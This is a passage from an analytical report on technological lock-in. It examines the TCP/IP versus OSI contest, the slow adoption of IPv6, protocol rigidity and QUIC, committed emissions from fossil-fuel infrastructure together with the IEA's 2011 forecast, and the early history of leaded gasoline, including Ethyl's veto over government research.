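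Counts of actual use soon provided evidence against the forecast. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, accepted the recommendation but noted that OSI products were not yet on sale, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*. In August 1986, 65 vendors sent people to a TCP/IP workshop that Lynch organised, and the next year a newsletter listed more than 140 vendors offering or developing TCP/IP products. Average attendance at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group that writes the internet's standards, rose from 25 in 1986 to 103 in 1988. Barton Burstein, a marketing manager at an equipment company, said in 1987 that OSI had no product and that TCP/IP had five to six times as many customers and vendors.

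Anyone could have collected these figures, but the US government still made OSI compulsory. According to the *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted GOSIP, its version of the OSI standards, in February 1989 and enforced it from August 1990 for all new federal networking purchases and major upgrades.

Officials had some reason to believe that OSI would catch up. Managers of the internet's government-subsidised backbone did not allow commercial traffic until 1992, so a business that wanted to connect different makes of computer could not simply join. But OSI was slow and expensive. Its committees could not choose between two basic designs for moving packets, so they included both, and companies had to buy the standards from ISO on paper. Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system came with TCP/IP at almost no extra charge, and ARPA had helped universities to get cheap machines that ran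 it. Each of those machines made TCP/IP more useful to the next site. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013), an engineer who had lived through the contest, called this head start "a Big Deal".

OSI's own engineers saw the change before their governments did. Brian Carpenter, one of its advocates, gave a talk in 1989 titled "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. In 1991 the French network designer Louis Pouzin observed that official policies still recommended OSI while people found it easier to connect their machines with TCP. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards) was still advising on how to choose between the two in *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992).

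The government reopened the question of its OSI mandate in October 1993. According to NIST's *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility*, many agencies had already invested heavily in the internet's protocols, which had more commercial products than OSI. The panel's draft, in January 1994, recommended that federal buyers treat internet standards as equal to those of the recognised international bodies. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, welcomed this and remarked that the people who had to make networks function had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". The panel finished that spring, and NIST later confirmed that the mandate had ended.

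The government took about seven years to act on what Burstein had said in public. Outsiders could see the signal by 1987, and the government had the power to change its own purchasing rules. The signal was also fairly easy to distinguish from noise, since a fivefold lead in products is large and OSI had nothing on sale that could reverse it. Officials missed it because they were counting commitments, which help a technology in a market with increasing returns only when they lead to use or persuade others to buy. OSI's promises did persuade people for a while, which is presumably why the forecast seemed safe.

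The last chance to switch cheaply from TCP to OSI came sometime between 1985 and 1987, and even then it was mainly theoretical, because a buyer could not have bought a complete OSI network. By 1993, switching would have meant abandoning large existing investments. Keeping TCP itself lost little, since the committee had found neither protocol superior. Keeping IP's addresses lost more, because OSI's counterpart to IP already had a flexible addressing scheme. The committee had described that scheme in 1985 but had not treated it as a reason to switch.

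### IPv4 and IPv6

By 1990 internet addresses had begun to run short, though the world had used only a small part of them. Registries handed them out in blocks of three fixed sizes. The smallest held about 250 addresses, too few for many organisations, so they asked for the middle size, which held about 65,000. In August 1990 Frank Solensky and colleagues told an IETF meeting that at the current rate the middle-sized blocks would be gone by March 1994. The blocks lasted beyond that date because engineers took the forecast seriously and in 1993 began to allocate blocks of any size. The warning was useful because it helped prevent what it predicted, though comparing predictions with outcomes would make it look like a false alarm.

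The next forecast proved accurate. In 1994 an IETF working group estimated that the supply of IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central registry handed out its last blocks in February 2011, seventeen years later.

Acting on it was harder. At a meeting in July 1992 the internet's governing board recommended that engineers consider OSI's counterpart to IP, which had longer addresses and, by Callon's account, had begun as the pumpkin paper. Russell describes hundreds of engineers howling in protest and then removing their leaders. Crocker (2013, in *OSI*), who helped run the IETF at the time, considers that a gross mischaracterisation. He thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance in a fair comparison, and that engineers were angry because the board had chosen early and because they were already frustrated with how it used its authority. On either account, nobody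 could any longer decide for everyone, as ARPA had in 1983.

The IETF designed its own replacement for IPv4, called IP version 6 (IPv6), and published it in the mid-1990s. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, so in practice they will not run out. But a machine that supports only IPv4 cannot process IPv6 packets, which left the internet with the same problem the ARPANET had in 1982.

The stopgaps then removed most of the urgency. In 1994 Kjeld Egevang and Paul Francis described network address translation, in which an office or household shares one public address and a device at the boundary keeps track of which packet belongs to which machine. They offered it as a short-term measure and warned that it might be unsuitable even as that, because an address would no longer identify one machine. Almost every home router now uses it. Of the two quantities that date a lock-in, translation kept down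 *W*, the most that anyone would pay to leave IPv4, while *R*, the cost of leaving, grew with every new device.

A network that adds IPv6 gains no new contacts as long as every network it deals with still has IPv4. It must also run both systems until all of those networks have IPv6, unless it pays for equipment that translates between the two. If half of all networks have adopted IPv6, independently of one another, only a quarter of pairs can use it from end to end. Each network pays its own costs now, but most of the benefit, the end of IPv4, arrives only after the last network moves.

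Postel's arithmetic from 1981 explains why a transition between protocols can take so long. Machines that run both protocols reduce the load on the relays, which makes the transition manageable, but they also reduce the pressure to switch on those who have not. In 1982 ARPA used a deadline to make up for the lost pressure, but nobody could set one for IPv6.

Adoption has been slow as a result. Russell put IPv6 at about 1% of global internet traffic in 2013, about seventeen years after it was defined. Google reported that just under half of its users reached it over IPv6 in 2025. One figure measures traffic and the other users, but adoption has grown. Cerf (2024) still considered IPv6 "far less implemented than need be" in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 50, Issue 6 (Xerox Alto TCP and the ICCB)*.

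Much of the growth came from companies with few IPv4 addresses. Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that opened to the public in 2016, built its network around IPv6 and translates traffic when its customers visit sites that only support IPv4. Scarcity has also given IPv4 addresses a price. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud business began charging half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year. Changes like this can end a lock-in because they raise *W* for each network separately, without requiring all the networks to act together.

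Changing the protocols was easy from 1980 to 1982, but it quickly became impractical after that. A replacement would still have been feasible in 1992, though it would have meant changing about a million machines, and the engineers at that meeting knew they needed one. By the end of the 1990s, with tens of millions of machines and no common authority, nobody could have organised a switch on terms that users would accept. People at the time had a public and reliable signal of lock-in, but no one had the power to act on it.

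### Measuring how rigid a protocol has become

TCP became fixed without anyone deciding that it should, and few people noticed. Its designers had left room in each packet for options so that later engineers could add features, and machines were supposed to ignore options they did not recognise. Later, firewalls, address translators and other equipment became common between the two ends of a connection. Much of this equipment inspects TCP's fields, and some of it alters or drops whatever its makers did not anticipate. It can therefore block a new feature even when both ends have agreed to use it.

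Engineers can test for this directly. In 2011 Michio Honda and colleagues reported sending specially made TCP packets from 142 networks in 24 countries to a server they controlled, and comparing what arrived with what they had sent. Equipment on at least a quarter of the routes interfered with TCP beyond ordinary blocking. On the port normally used for web pages, 14% of routes removed an unfamiliar option from the first packet of a connection, compared with 4% on a port with no standard use. They concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only with designs that allowed for such equipment and fell back to plain TCP when it interfered.

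The difference between 14% and 4% arose because operators had installed the most equipment for the most popular kind of traffic, which made TCP hardest to change where people used it most. The volunteers who ran the tests were not a random sample of the internet, and the percentages will have shifted since. But these figures measure part of the difficulty of changing TCP, whereas the counts of vendors in the 1980s measured only popularity.

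Google's engineers responded by developing QUIC, which they began in 2012 and the IETF standardised in 2021. QUIC does TCP's work but encrypts most of the control information that TCP sends in the open. This protects users' privacy and stops equipment along the route from reading those fields and coming to depend on their present form. In 2016, while Google was still changing the protocol, it altered a single bit in a part of the packet that was still visible, and users behind one maker's firewall began to lose their connections. The firewall had been using the byte containing that bit to recognise QUIC.

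Google could introduce QUIC quickly because it controlled both a popular browser and the servers of popular sites, which gave it some of the power that ARPA once had over both ends of a connection. QUIC also travels inside packets of an older and simpler protocol, UDP, because existing equipment would have blocked an unfamiliar protocol at that level. QUIC therefore avoids TCP's rigidity but still depends on a layer that is itself hard to change.

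The last easy chance to avoid lock-in of TCP's options probably passed in the late 1990s or early 2000s, as firewalls and address translators spread, but no one was measuring at the time, so the date is a guess. The first of the four conditions failed, because there was no signal until somebody sent an unfamiliar packet to see what would happen, and hardly anybody had a reason to. Google's Chrome browser has routinely run this kind of test since 2016. When it opens an encrypted connection, it includes meaningless values chosen at random from a reserved set, which a correct server ignores. A faulty server fails at once, while its makers can still fix it easily.

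## Long-lived equipment: fossil fuels

A coal-fired power station can stay in use for forty years because most of its cost comes at the start, which is a simpler reason than the one that keeps a protocol in use. Once the station is built, the owner pays mainly for fuel, labour and repairs, and will keep it open as long as those running costs stay below the full cost of a replacement, including construction.

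Suppose an old coal plant costs $35 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity to run. Including construction, a new coal plant would cost $70 per MWh and a new cleaner plant $60. A utility with no plant would choose the cleaner one, but a utility that already has the old coal plant would pay $25 more per MWh if it switched, which is its reversal cost. An unpaid loan on the old plant doesn't change that figure, but it matters a great deal to the owner and the bank, as debt will to the companies now borrowing to build AI data centres.

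Lock-in caused by long-lived equipment, called capital lock-in, wears off as the equipment ages and repairs become more expensive. It can end earlier if replacements become cheap enough, or if a government taxes emissions heavily enough, to make switching worthwhile. But contracts can prevent this. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) points out that many coal plants have long-term agreements to sell their power, which protect them from competition with cheaper renewable energy.

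Gregory Unruh argued in a 1999 doctoral thesis at Tufts University that fossil fuels can stay in use even when old plants wear out and cheaper replacements exist, which he called carbon lock-in. Power stations, pipelines and cars develop together with the firms that run them, the agencies that regulate them and the habits of the people who use them, and each supports the others. A utility that closes an old coal plant, for example, already has the railway line, trained staff and permits for another one. Unruh wanted to explain why clean technologies that seemed to save money were spreading so slowly. His idea is close to Hughes's technological momentum. It is hard to test because these technologies may also spread slowly if they have costs that the estimates leave out.

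### Counting emissions in advance

Capital lock-in is easier to measure than the other kinds, because researchers can list the equipment. The carbon dioxide (CO2) that existing equipment will release if its owners go on using it as usual is its committed emissions:

committed emissions = capacity × hours run per year × emissions per MWh × years of life left, summed over all plants

A 1,000-megawatt coal plant that runs at 50% of capacity generates 4.38 million MWh a year. If it emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, that is about 3.94 million tonnes a year, or about 118 million tonnes if the plant has 30 years left.

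The plant's age matters as much as its size. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11 years old in China and nearly 40 in the United States. With a 40-year life, the plant in this example would still emit about 114 million tonnes if it were the average Chinese age, and under 2 million if it were the average American age. The second figure is too low because many American plants run for longer than 40 years, so the method depends heavily on the lifetime that researchers assume.

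In 2010, Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews published an early global estimate of the committed emissions of all existing equipment, which they put at about 500 billion tonnes. They calculated that these emissions alone would warm the planet to about 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels, and concluded that the most threatening sources of emissions had not yet been built.

Many of those sources were built over the next few years. In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that equipment standing at the end of 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Power plants that companies had proposed or begun to build would add 188 billion. The total of 846 billion exceeded the 580 billion tonnes they took as the most the world could emit and still have an even chance of limiting warming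 to 1.5°C. It was also more than half of the 1,170 to 1,500 billion that would be left for 2°C.

The 658 billion tonnes could be as low as 226 billion or as high as 1,479 billion. The low figure assumes that power plants and factories last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity, and the high one assumes 60 years at 80%. Tong and colleagues thought that owners probably would not recover their investment at the low end. Changing the assumed lifetime by even five years moves the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes.

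The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave almost the same central figures in 2022, 660 and 850 billion tonnes. Tsinghua University's *Development of Global Energy Infrastructure Emissions Database (GID)* (2023) added oil refineries and extended the plant records to 2021. Anyone with such records can recalculate the total every year, which nobody could have done for the dependence on TCP/IP in the 1980s.

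### Coal in industrial Britain

Britain came to depend on coal long before anyone built a power station. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that an acre of woodland, cut no faster than it grows, gives about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. Britain mined roughly 3 million tons a year around 1700, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken 3 million acres, about a twentieth of the island. By 1800 it mined about 15 million tons a year, and the woodland needed to replace it would have covered more than a quarter of the island, much of it land that people needed for food. Going back to wood for heating would therefore have been fairly easy until the early or middle eighteenth century, but prohibitively difficult by about 1800.

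Mills had an alternative for longer, because they could run on water. The historian Andreas Malm argues in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that cotton manufacturers switched to steam in the 1830s even though water power was still cheaper, partly because steam let them build in towns, where workers were easier to find.

Some people noticed the dependence while it was forming. John Williams, a mineral surveyor, warned in 1789 that Britain's prosperity would end when its mines ran out. In the best-known account, *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that British coal output had been growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, output would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million tons in 1961, and by 1970 the country would have used more coal than geologists thought it had within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons expected deeper mines to make coal more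 expensive, so that growth would stop before then and industry would move to countries with cheaper coal.

Jevons also considered wind, water, tides and petroleum as replacements for coal and found none of them adequate. He argued that more efficient engines would not help either, because people would find more uses for cheaper power and total consumption would rise, an effect that economists still call the Jevons paradox. John Stuart Mill cited the book in Parliament in 1866, the government set up a royal commission on coal supplies, and William Gladstone, who was in charge of the budget, used Jevons's argument to press for paying down the national debt while the country was still rich.

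None of them tried to end the dependence, and by then nobody could have done so cheaply. Jevons described the lock-in correctly, at least sixty years after it had set in, but he was wrong to predict that the danger was exhaustion. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, and the industry then declined because it lost customers to foreign mines and to oil and gas. He could not have known about the harm that did matter, because no one had yet calculated how much CO2 from coal would warm the climate.

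### Steam and gasoline cars

In the 1890s steam, electric and gasoline engines competed to power cars. Arthur used the contest as an example of his theory and dated gasoline's decisive edge over steam to 1896–98. Buyers and makers could hardly have seen that edge at the time. American manufacturers produced about 4,200 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and only 936 on gasoline. Albert Pope, whose company had bet on electric cars, reportedly said that nobody would choose to sit over an explosion. Dozens of steam car designs were available in 1904, and in 1906 a Stanley steamer set a speed record of about 127 miles an hour.

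Arthur's date is probably too early for lock-in, even if it is right for when gasoline gained an engineering edge, because a few thousand cars a year did not make a large installed base. A range of about 1900 to 1910 fits better. The White company, a leading maker of steam cars, switched to gasoline around 1910, two years after Ford introduced the Model T, and by then a new steam car had to compete with mass production. Nobody seems to have warned about the choice at the time. There was little reason to, since gasoline cars worked well and few people were measuring exhaust emissions.

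Long-lived equipment does not explain why the gasoline car then lasted for a century. Cars wear out quickly, and Tong and colleagues assume a life of 15 years. The system around them lasts longer, as Unruh's argument would suggest. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy, wrote in 2011 that the main lock-in in transport lay in car factories and filling stations, and that its figures for committed emissions could not capture it. Counting equipment therefore underestimates lock-in in transport, the sector where people's habits and the layout of cities matter most.

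### Power stations built after the warnings

In the power system, scientists warned of harm before most of the equipment was built. In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. In an appendix, Roger Revelle, Charles Keeling and three other scientists estimated that burning fossil fuels would raise the CO2 in the air by close to 25% by 2000, which might noticeably change the climate. They called this "a vast geophysical experiment". The only countermeasure they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, for perhaps $500 million a year. They did not discuss burning less fuel, or that this might become harder with every plant that utilities built.

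Utilities could have stopped using fossil fuels within a decade, at a cost. After the 1973 oil shock, France ordered nuclear reactors in large batches to depend less on imported oil, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. A government could therefore pay the reversal cost when it had a reason it considered strong enough, and for most governments in the 1970s climate change was not one.

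Most of today's committed emissions come from much newer plants. Of the fossil-fuelled generating capacity running in 2018, 49% had opened after 2004, and in China the share was 79%. Total committed emissions grew by 9% a year from 2002 to 2014, mainly because of China's industrial growth. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, so the people who ordered these plants could have known about the harm, and from 2010 they could also look up an estimate of the lock-in. They built the plants anyway because their countries needed electricity and no other source was as cheap at that scale.

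The modern power system therefore has no single date after which fossil fuels became expensive to abandon. For each plant, that date was when its owner signed the construction contract, and the owners of the largest group of plants signed between about 2000 and 2012.

### The forecast for 2017

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2011*, published that November, estimated when energy equipment would commit the world to all the emissions allowed under its 450 Scenario, a path with about an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. The scenario allowed the energy system to emit 747 billion tonnes of CO2 up to 2035. Existing equipment and plants under construction would emit 590 billion tonnes of that, or four-fifths, if they ran as usual. If governments put off strong action until 2015, the share would be almost 95%. If they waited until 2017, the equipment in place by then would "generate all the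 CO2 emissions allowed" until 2035. Any new equipment would then have to be zero-carbon, which the agency said would be extremely costly, or an older plant would have to close early to make room.

The IEA also estimated that waiting until 2015 would save $150 billion of investment in power generation before 2020 but add $650 billion between 2021 and 2035, or $4.30 for every $1 saved.

The IEA said explicitly that locked-in emissions could be avoided, but that avoiding them "does not make economic sense in the current policy context". Newspapers went further. An article reprinted as Resilience's *World headed for irreversible climate change — IEA* (2011) said that the last chance of preventing dangerous warming would be "lost for ever". The agency was partly to blame, since it had written of irreversible climate change if fossil fuel use kept rising, though it was describing the change in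 climate as irreversible, not the power stations. Its director, Maria van der Hoeven, told National Geographic (2011) that there was still time to act, but that the measures would get "viciously more expensive" each year.

Governments did not take the strong action the IEA had in mind. Nearly all of them adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, but few introduced the carbon prices in the 450 Scenario, so the forecast can be compared with the equipment that Tong and colleagues counted at the end of 2018. If emissions from that equipment started at 33 billion tonnes a year and fell in a straight line to zero over forty years, they would total 660 billion tonnes, almost exactly the published figure, and about 440 billion of that would come by 2035. The world's energy system emitted about 260 billion tonnes from 2011 to 2018, which left about 490 billion of the IEA's 747 billion. By this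 rough check, existing equipment had taken up about nine-tenths of what remained by the end of 2018, so the forecast was a year or two early but its accounting was good.

It was much less accurate as a statement about 2°C. The allowance covered emissions only until 2035, in one scenario, and the limit on total emissions is looser. Scientists have also raised that limit since 2011. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimates that from January 2026 the world could still emit 1,055 billion tonnes and have a reasonable chance of staying within 2°C. That is about 25 years of emissions at the current rate. The infrastructure that existed in 2017 did not use up that amount.

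The IEA's least accurate expectation was that zero-carbon equipment would be extremely costly. The table compares its 2011 projections for 2035 with what existed at the end of 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the IEA's own later counts.

| | 2010 | Central projection for 2035 | 450 Scenario for 2035 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
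| Solar panels (GW) | 38 | 499 | 901 | about 1,860 |
| Wind (GW) | 195 | 1,102 | 1,685 | about 1,130 |
| Nuclear (GW) | 393 | 633 | 865 | about 380 |
| Electric and plug-in hybrid cars (millions) | 0 | 31 | 420 | about 58 |

By 2024, solar power was already double the 2°C path's figure for 2035. Wind had reached its central projection, and nuclear power had not grown.

Cost explains most of the difference. The International Renewable Energy Agency puts the average full cost of electricity from new large solar plants at about $417 per MWh in 2010 and $43 in 2024. Onshore wind fell from about $113 to $34, and battery packs became about 90% cheaper. For the old coal plant that costs $35 per MWh to run, the gap to new solar power was $382 in 2010 and $8 in 2024. The plant emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, so closing that gap would have taken a carbon price of about $424 a tonne in 2010 and about $9 in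 2024. By 2024, new wind power was cheaper than running the old plant even without a carbon price. These figures understate the cost of renewables, because solar panels produce nothing at night and a grid that relies on them has to pay for storage or spare capacity, but that extra cost is too small to cancel the fall.

The cost of reversal depends on the price of the alternative as well as on the stock of existing equipment. The IEA had treated this cost as one that only rises, because the stock grows with every year of delay. But the price of solar panels fell as makers learned from each new factory, through the same feedback that Arthur described. Subsidies in Germany from 2000, and later in China, had paid for much of the early learning. Arthur's advice that governments should act at the outset proved right for solar panels, although coal had won its market long before.

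Early closures helped less than falling costs did. American utilities cut their coal capacity from over 300 GW in 2011 to under 180 GW in 2024, but most of the plants they closed were old and would have emitted little in their remaining years. The world's coal capacity grew over the same period.

The forecast's general direction has held up. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.4% to 38.2 billion tonnes, still about a tenth higher than in 2011. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles met two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and much of the fall came from oil, which the conflict with Iran had made scarce. The researchers do not yet see a lasting decline. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, the agency now thinks emissions may have peaked in 2025 and expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, compared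 with more than 3.5°C in its central projection in 2011. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) considers 1.5°C no longer plausible and 2°C extremely challenging.

### Irreversible, or expensive?

The evidence suggests that, for equipment at least, the IEA was describing a cost that governments did not want to pay rather than something irreversible. Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial plants accounted for 519 billion of the 658 billion tonnes of CO2, but for only about $5 trillion of the $22 trillion that all emitting equipment was worth. That is roughly $10 of equipment per tonne. Buying out every owner at that price would not cover replacements, but it would be far cheaper per tonne than scrapping cars, which made up about two-thirds of the value and less than a tenth of the emissions.

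In an auction in late 2020, Germany agreed to pay the owners of 4.8 GW of hard-coal plants an average of about €66,000 per megawatt to close them. The plants included Moorburg, a 1.6 GW station near Hamburg that had opened only in 2015. If a plant like the one in the worked example would otherwise have run until Germany's legal deadline of 2038, that payment comes to about €1 per tonne avoided. The price was low partly because carbon prices had already made many of the plants unprofitable, and because the law would force any remaining plants to close, eventually without compensation. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* calls such payments a "pay-to-break" mechanism because they also buy owners out of long contracts.

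Britain instead used a tax to set a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, and raised it in 2015 to a level that added about £16 to the cost of each MWh from coal. Coal's share of electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 5% in 2018, and the last station closed in 2024. Britain's coal plants were old and it had gas to replace them, so a country with young plants and little gas would find this harder.

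The argument that fossil fuel lock-in is closer to irreversible rests on the system around the plants. Gunnar Luderer, an energy researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, told Inside Climate News for *How Much Global Warming Is Fossil Fuel Infrastructure Locking In?* that emissions from ships, factories and other things not yet built would probably outweigh the emissions avoided by closing plants early. If so, the lock-in comes from what people will keep ordering, as Unruh argues, and buying out old plants would not end it.

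Closing coal plants early can also remove the option of fitting them with carbon capture, which traps CO2 before it leaves the chimney. *Technology interactions reshape the economics of China's coal power decarbonization* (2026) models this for China and finds that retiring plants after 30 years removes many of the cheap opportunities for capture, so the country must rely more on other low-carbon electricity. This would have been a serious objection to early closure in 2011, when the IEA expected capture to provide almost a fifth of the extra emissions cuts, but it is weaker now that solar and wind power are cheap and carbon capture has hardly spread.

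By this report's definitions, fossil power was locked in during the 2010s and is becoming less so, because the cost of moving away from it has fallen towards what governments will pay. The delay still did permanent harm, because CO2 accumulates in the air and closing a plant in 2026 does not remove what it emitted during the delay.

The same kind of decision is now coming up for natural gas. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* warns that companies are building so many export terminals for liquefied gas that the market could have a surplus of 65 billion cubic metres in 2030. The exporters hope to sell it to emerging Asian economies, many of which are going straight from coal to renewables. A government that has not yet approved an import terminal can still avoid this lock-in at almost no cost.

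## Control of the evidence: leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline needed hardly any new equipment when it went on sale. Filling stations could add the lead to fuel they already had, and the cars of the day ran with or without it. It later became hard to give up. Carmakers built engines that ran badly on lower-octane fuel, which raised *R*, the cost of leaving. Meanwhile, the company that sold the additive paid for most of the research into whether it did harm, which held down *W*, the most that anyone would pay to leave.

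### Why engines came to need lead

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then lights it. The more it compresses the mixture, the more work it gets from a gallon. But at high compression, the ordinary gasoline of the 1920s burned too violently, an effect called knock that could damage the engine. In December 1921 a General Motors laboratory found that a few grams of a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Thomas Midgley, who ran the fuel work there and later developed the first CFC refrigerants, estimated in 1923 that the additive could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year. Kovarik adds that a penny's worth would treat a gallon.

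Midgley's superior, Charles Kettering, wanted the additive mainly to make better engines possible. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records him explaining that the company had to get the new fuel to drivers before it could usefully redesign the cars. Few people would buy a car that knocked on every fuel sold nearby. Once the fuel was widely available, carmakers could raise their engines' compression, and each new model would give filling stations another reason to stock the fuel. In 1924 an editorial in the American Journal of Public Health reported that Midgley and a colleague thought all gasoline would eventually contain such an additive. The feedback that would tie cars to lead was therefore publicly known, though it was presented as an engineering plan.

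### The warnings of 1922

In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned a senior colleague of "a serious menace to the public health". The historians Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) that Clark knew of several serious poisonings in early production and expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The colleague wanted the Service to run experiments. The head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He preferred to rely on industry for the data. In effect, he was proposing to learn about the harm through widespread use, which would also make the fuel hard to withdraw.

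In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on the public. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it very seriously but had "no actual experimental data". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Sales began about a month later, on 1 February 1923.

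In 1922 General Motors approached Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gas during the First World War. He wanted more freedom than the company offered, and the kind of study he had in mind would have cost at least $15,000. By Midgley's estimate, $15,000 was less than four hours' income from the additive. The company rejected Henderson's terms and did not pursue the study.

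### A study the seller could veto

Cumming's service had no money for a study, so the Bureau of Mines, another federal agency, did one that General Motors paid for. Rosner and Markowitz trace the terms through successive contracts. In September 1923 the Bureau agreed to issue no press reports during the work. In June 1924 it agreed to send the company its manuscripts for comment and criticism before publication. Two months later General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and the new company asked the Bureau to submit papers for "comment, criticism, and approval". The Bureau accepted, which gave Ethyl a veto over government research. Officials had already begun to leave the word "lead" out of their letters so that a leak to the newspapers would do less damage.

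The company shared good news about the study despite the secrecy. In July 1924 its research director told the American Medical Association that the study would show no danger of lead poisoning, even from prolonged exposure to exhaust.

Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead unit at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The Bureau released its favourable findings on leaded gasoline the day after the fifth death. Critics soon pointed out that it had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not build up as it would in a garage. Henderson noted in a letter that the Bureau itself expected garage workers to face a risk comparable to that of painters, many of whom got lead poisoning.

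Ethyl's veto did not keep this study from the public, and outsiders exposed its flaws. The company gained more from deciding when the results appeared and from the lack of any other study to compare them with. It also had secret help from Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial health specialist in Ohio, who was a consultant to Ethyl while advising a labour group that opposed the fuel. He passed the group's criticisms to the government in advance and wrote an unsigned editorial in the American Journal of Public Health that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety".

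### Bans, a suspension and a prediction

After the deaths, New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and many other places banned the fuel. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. The New Zealand Times reported in *Petrol Madness* (1925) that New Yorkers called the fuel "loony gas".

Midgley defended the product on its record. In The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), he said Ethyl had sold about 300 million gallons through 20,000 filling stations in 28 states and had not found one station or garage worker who had been harmed. He called this better than any laboratory test, but admitted that the company had never tested the effects of exhaust in the streets. Ethyl had suspended sales three days earlier, on 5 May 1925.

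The 300 million gallons were spread over 27 months, or about 133 million gallons a year. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925, so leaded fuel had only about 1% of the market. Nobody could have learned from such limited use what would happen if every car ran on leaded fuel. Joseph Aub, a lead specialist at Harvard, calculated that if all the gasoline Americans were expected to burn in a year contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead across the country. By 1970, refiners were using more than four times as much lead a year.

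In a speech to the American Society of Safety Engineers on 21 April 1925, Henderson had said that leaded gasoline might kill enough people, soon enough, for Congress to pass a law. But he thought it more likely that conditions would worsen gradually, with poisoning coming on "so insidiously" that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. By then, he added, many "cars will have been sold that can only run on that fuel".

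Rosner and Markowitz place the remark at the conference that Cumming called for 20 May, but the speech of 21 April is the better date. Their notes also cite the New York Times of 22 April, which reported the April speech, and the prediction does not appear in Henderson's May speech as the U.S. Public Health Service printed it. Their quotation also omits the words about cars that can only run on the fuel, which turn a warning about health into one about lock-in. Henderson had identified the installed base, explained why it would grow unnoticed, and correctly predicted the order of events.

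The previous autumn he had also told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause poisoning and mania in people nearby, but no such case came to light. Someone who had heard both forecasts in 1925 had little way to tell which to believe, and Midgley's two years of sales seemed to count against both.

### The case for the fuel

The companies' best argument at the May conference was that leaded gasoline would save oil. Government geologists thought American reserves might run out within a few decades. Kettering said high-compression engines could go at least 50% further on a gallon and might eventually double the distance. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said the companies could not justify abandoning it because of fears. He said they would stop if someone proved the danger.

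Most health officials agreed that they lacked the proof. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner and president of the American Public Health Association, had arranged interviews with 170 people who had handled the fuel or the concentrated additive for an average of more than 11 months. Nine had been ill, but none of the illnesses seemed to come from the fuel. He also observed that cars killed about one person a day in Detroit and that nobody had proposed to ban them. Cumming could not have banned leaded gasoline even if he had wanted to, because no federal law gave him the power.

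Opponents wanted to reverse the burden of proof. The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated the New Jersey workers thought the fuel was suspect and should stay off the market until someone had shown it was safe. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that a factory could control its own conditions and asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She refused to believe that lead was the only cure for engine knock. She recalled that during the war Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish on its fighter planes after 12 deaths, even though it badly needed the planes.

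She was right that other cures existed. Midgley had told chemists in April that lead was the only one known, but he had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene also worked. Kovarik quotes him privately calling alcohol "the fuel of the future". At the conference, Howard himself mentioned that 70% of the motor fuel used in Baltimore in 1923 had contained benzol, a fuel made mostly of benzene, though he correctly pointed out that benzol was poisonous too. Alcohol was safer, but treating the whole country's gasoline would have taken about 2 billion gallons a year, far more than American distilleries made.

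That difficulty mattered less than it seemed, because only high-compression engines needed a cure for knock and hardly anyone owned such an engine yet. Alcohol also had no company like Ethyl promoting it. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can profit by promoting it, but anyone could distil alcohol, while General Motors controlled the lead additive.

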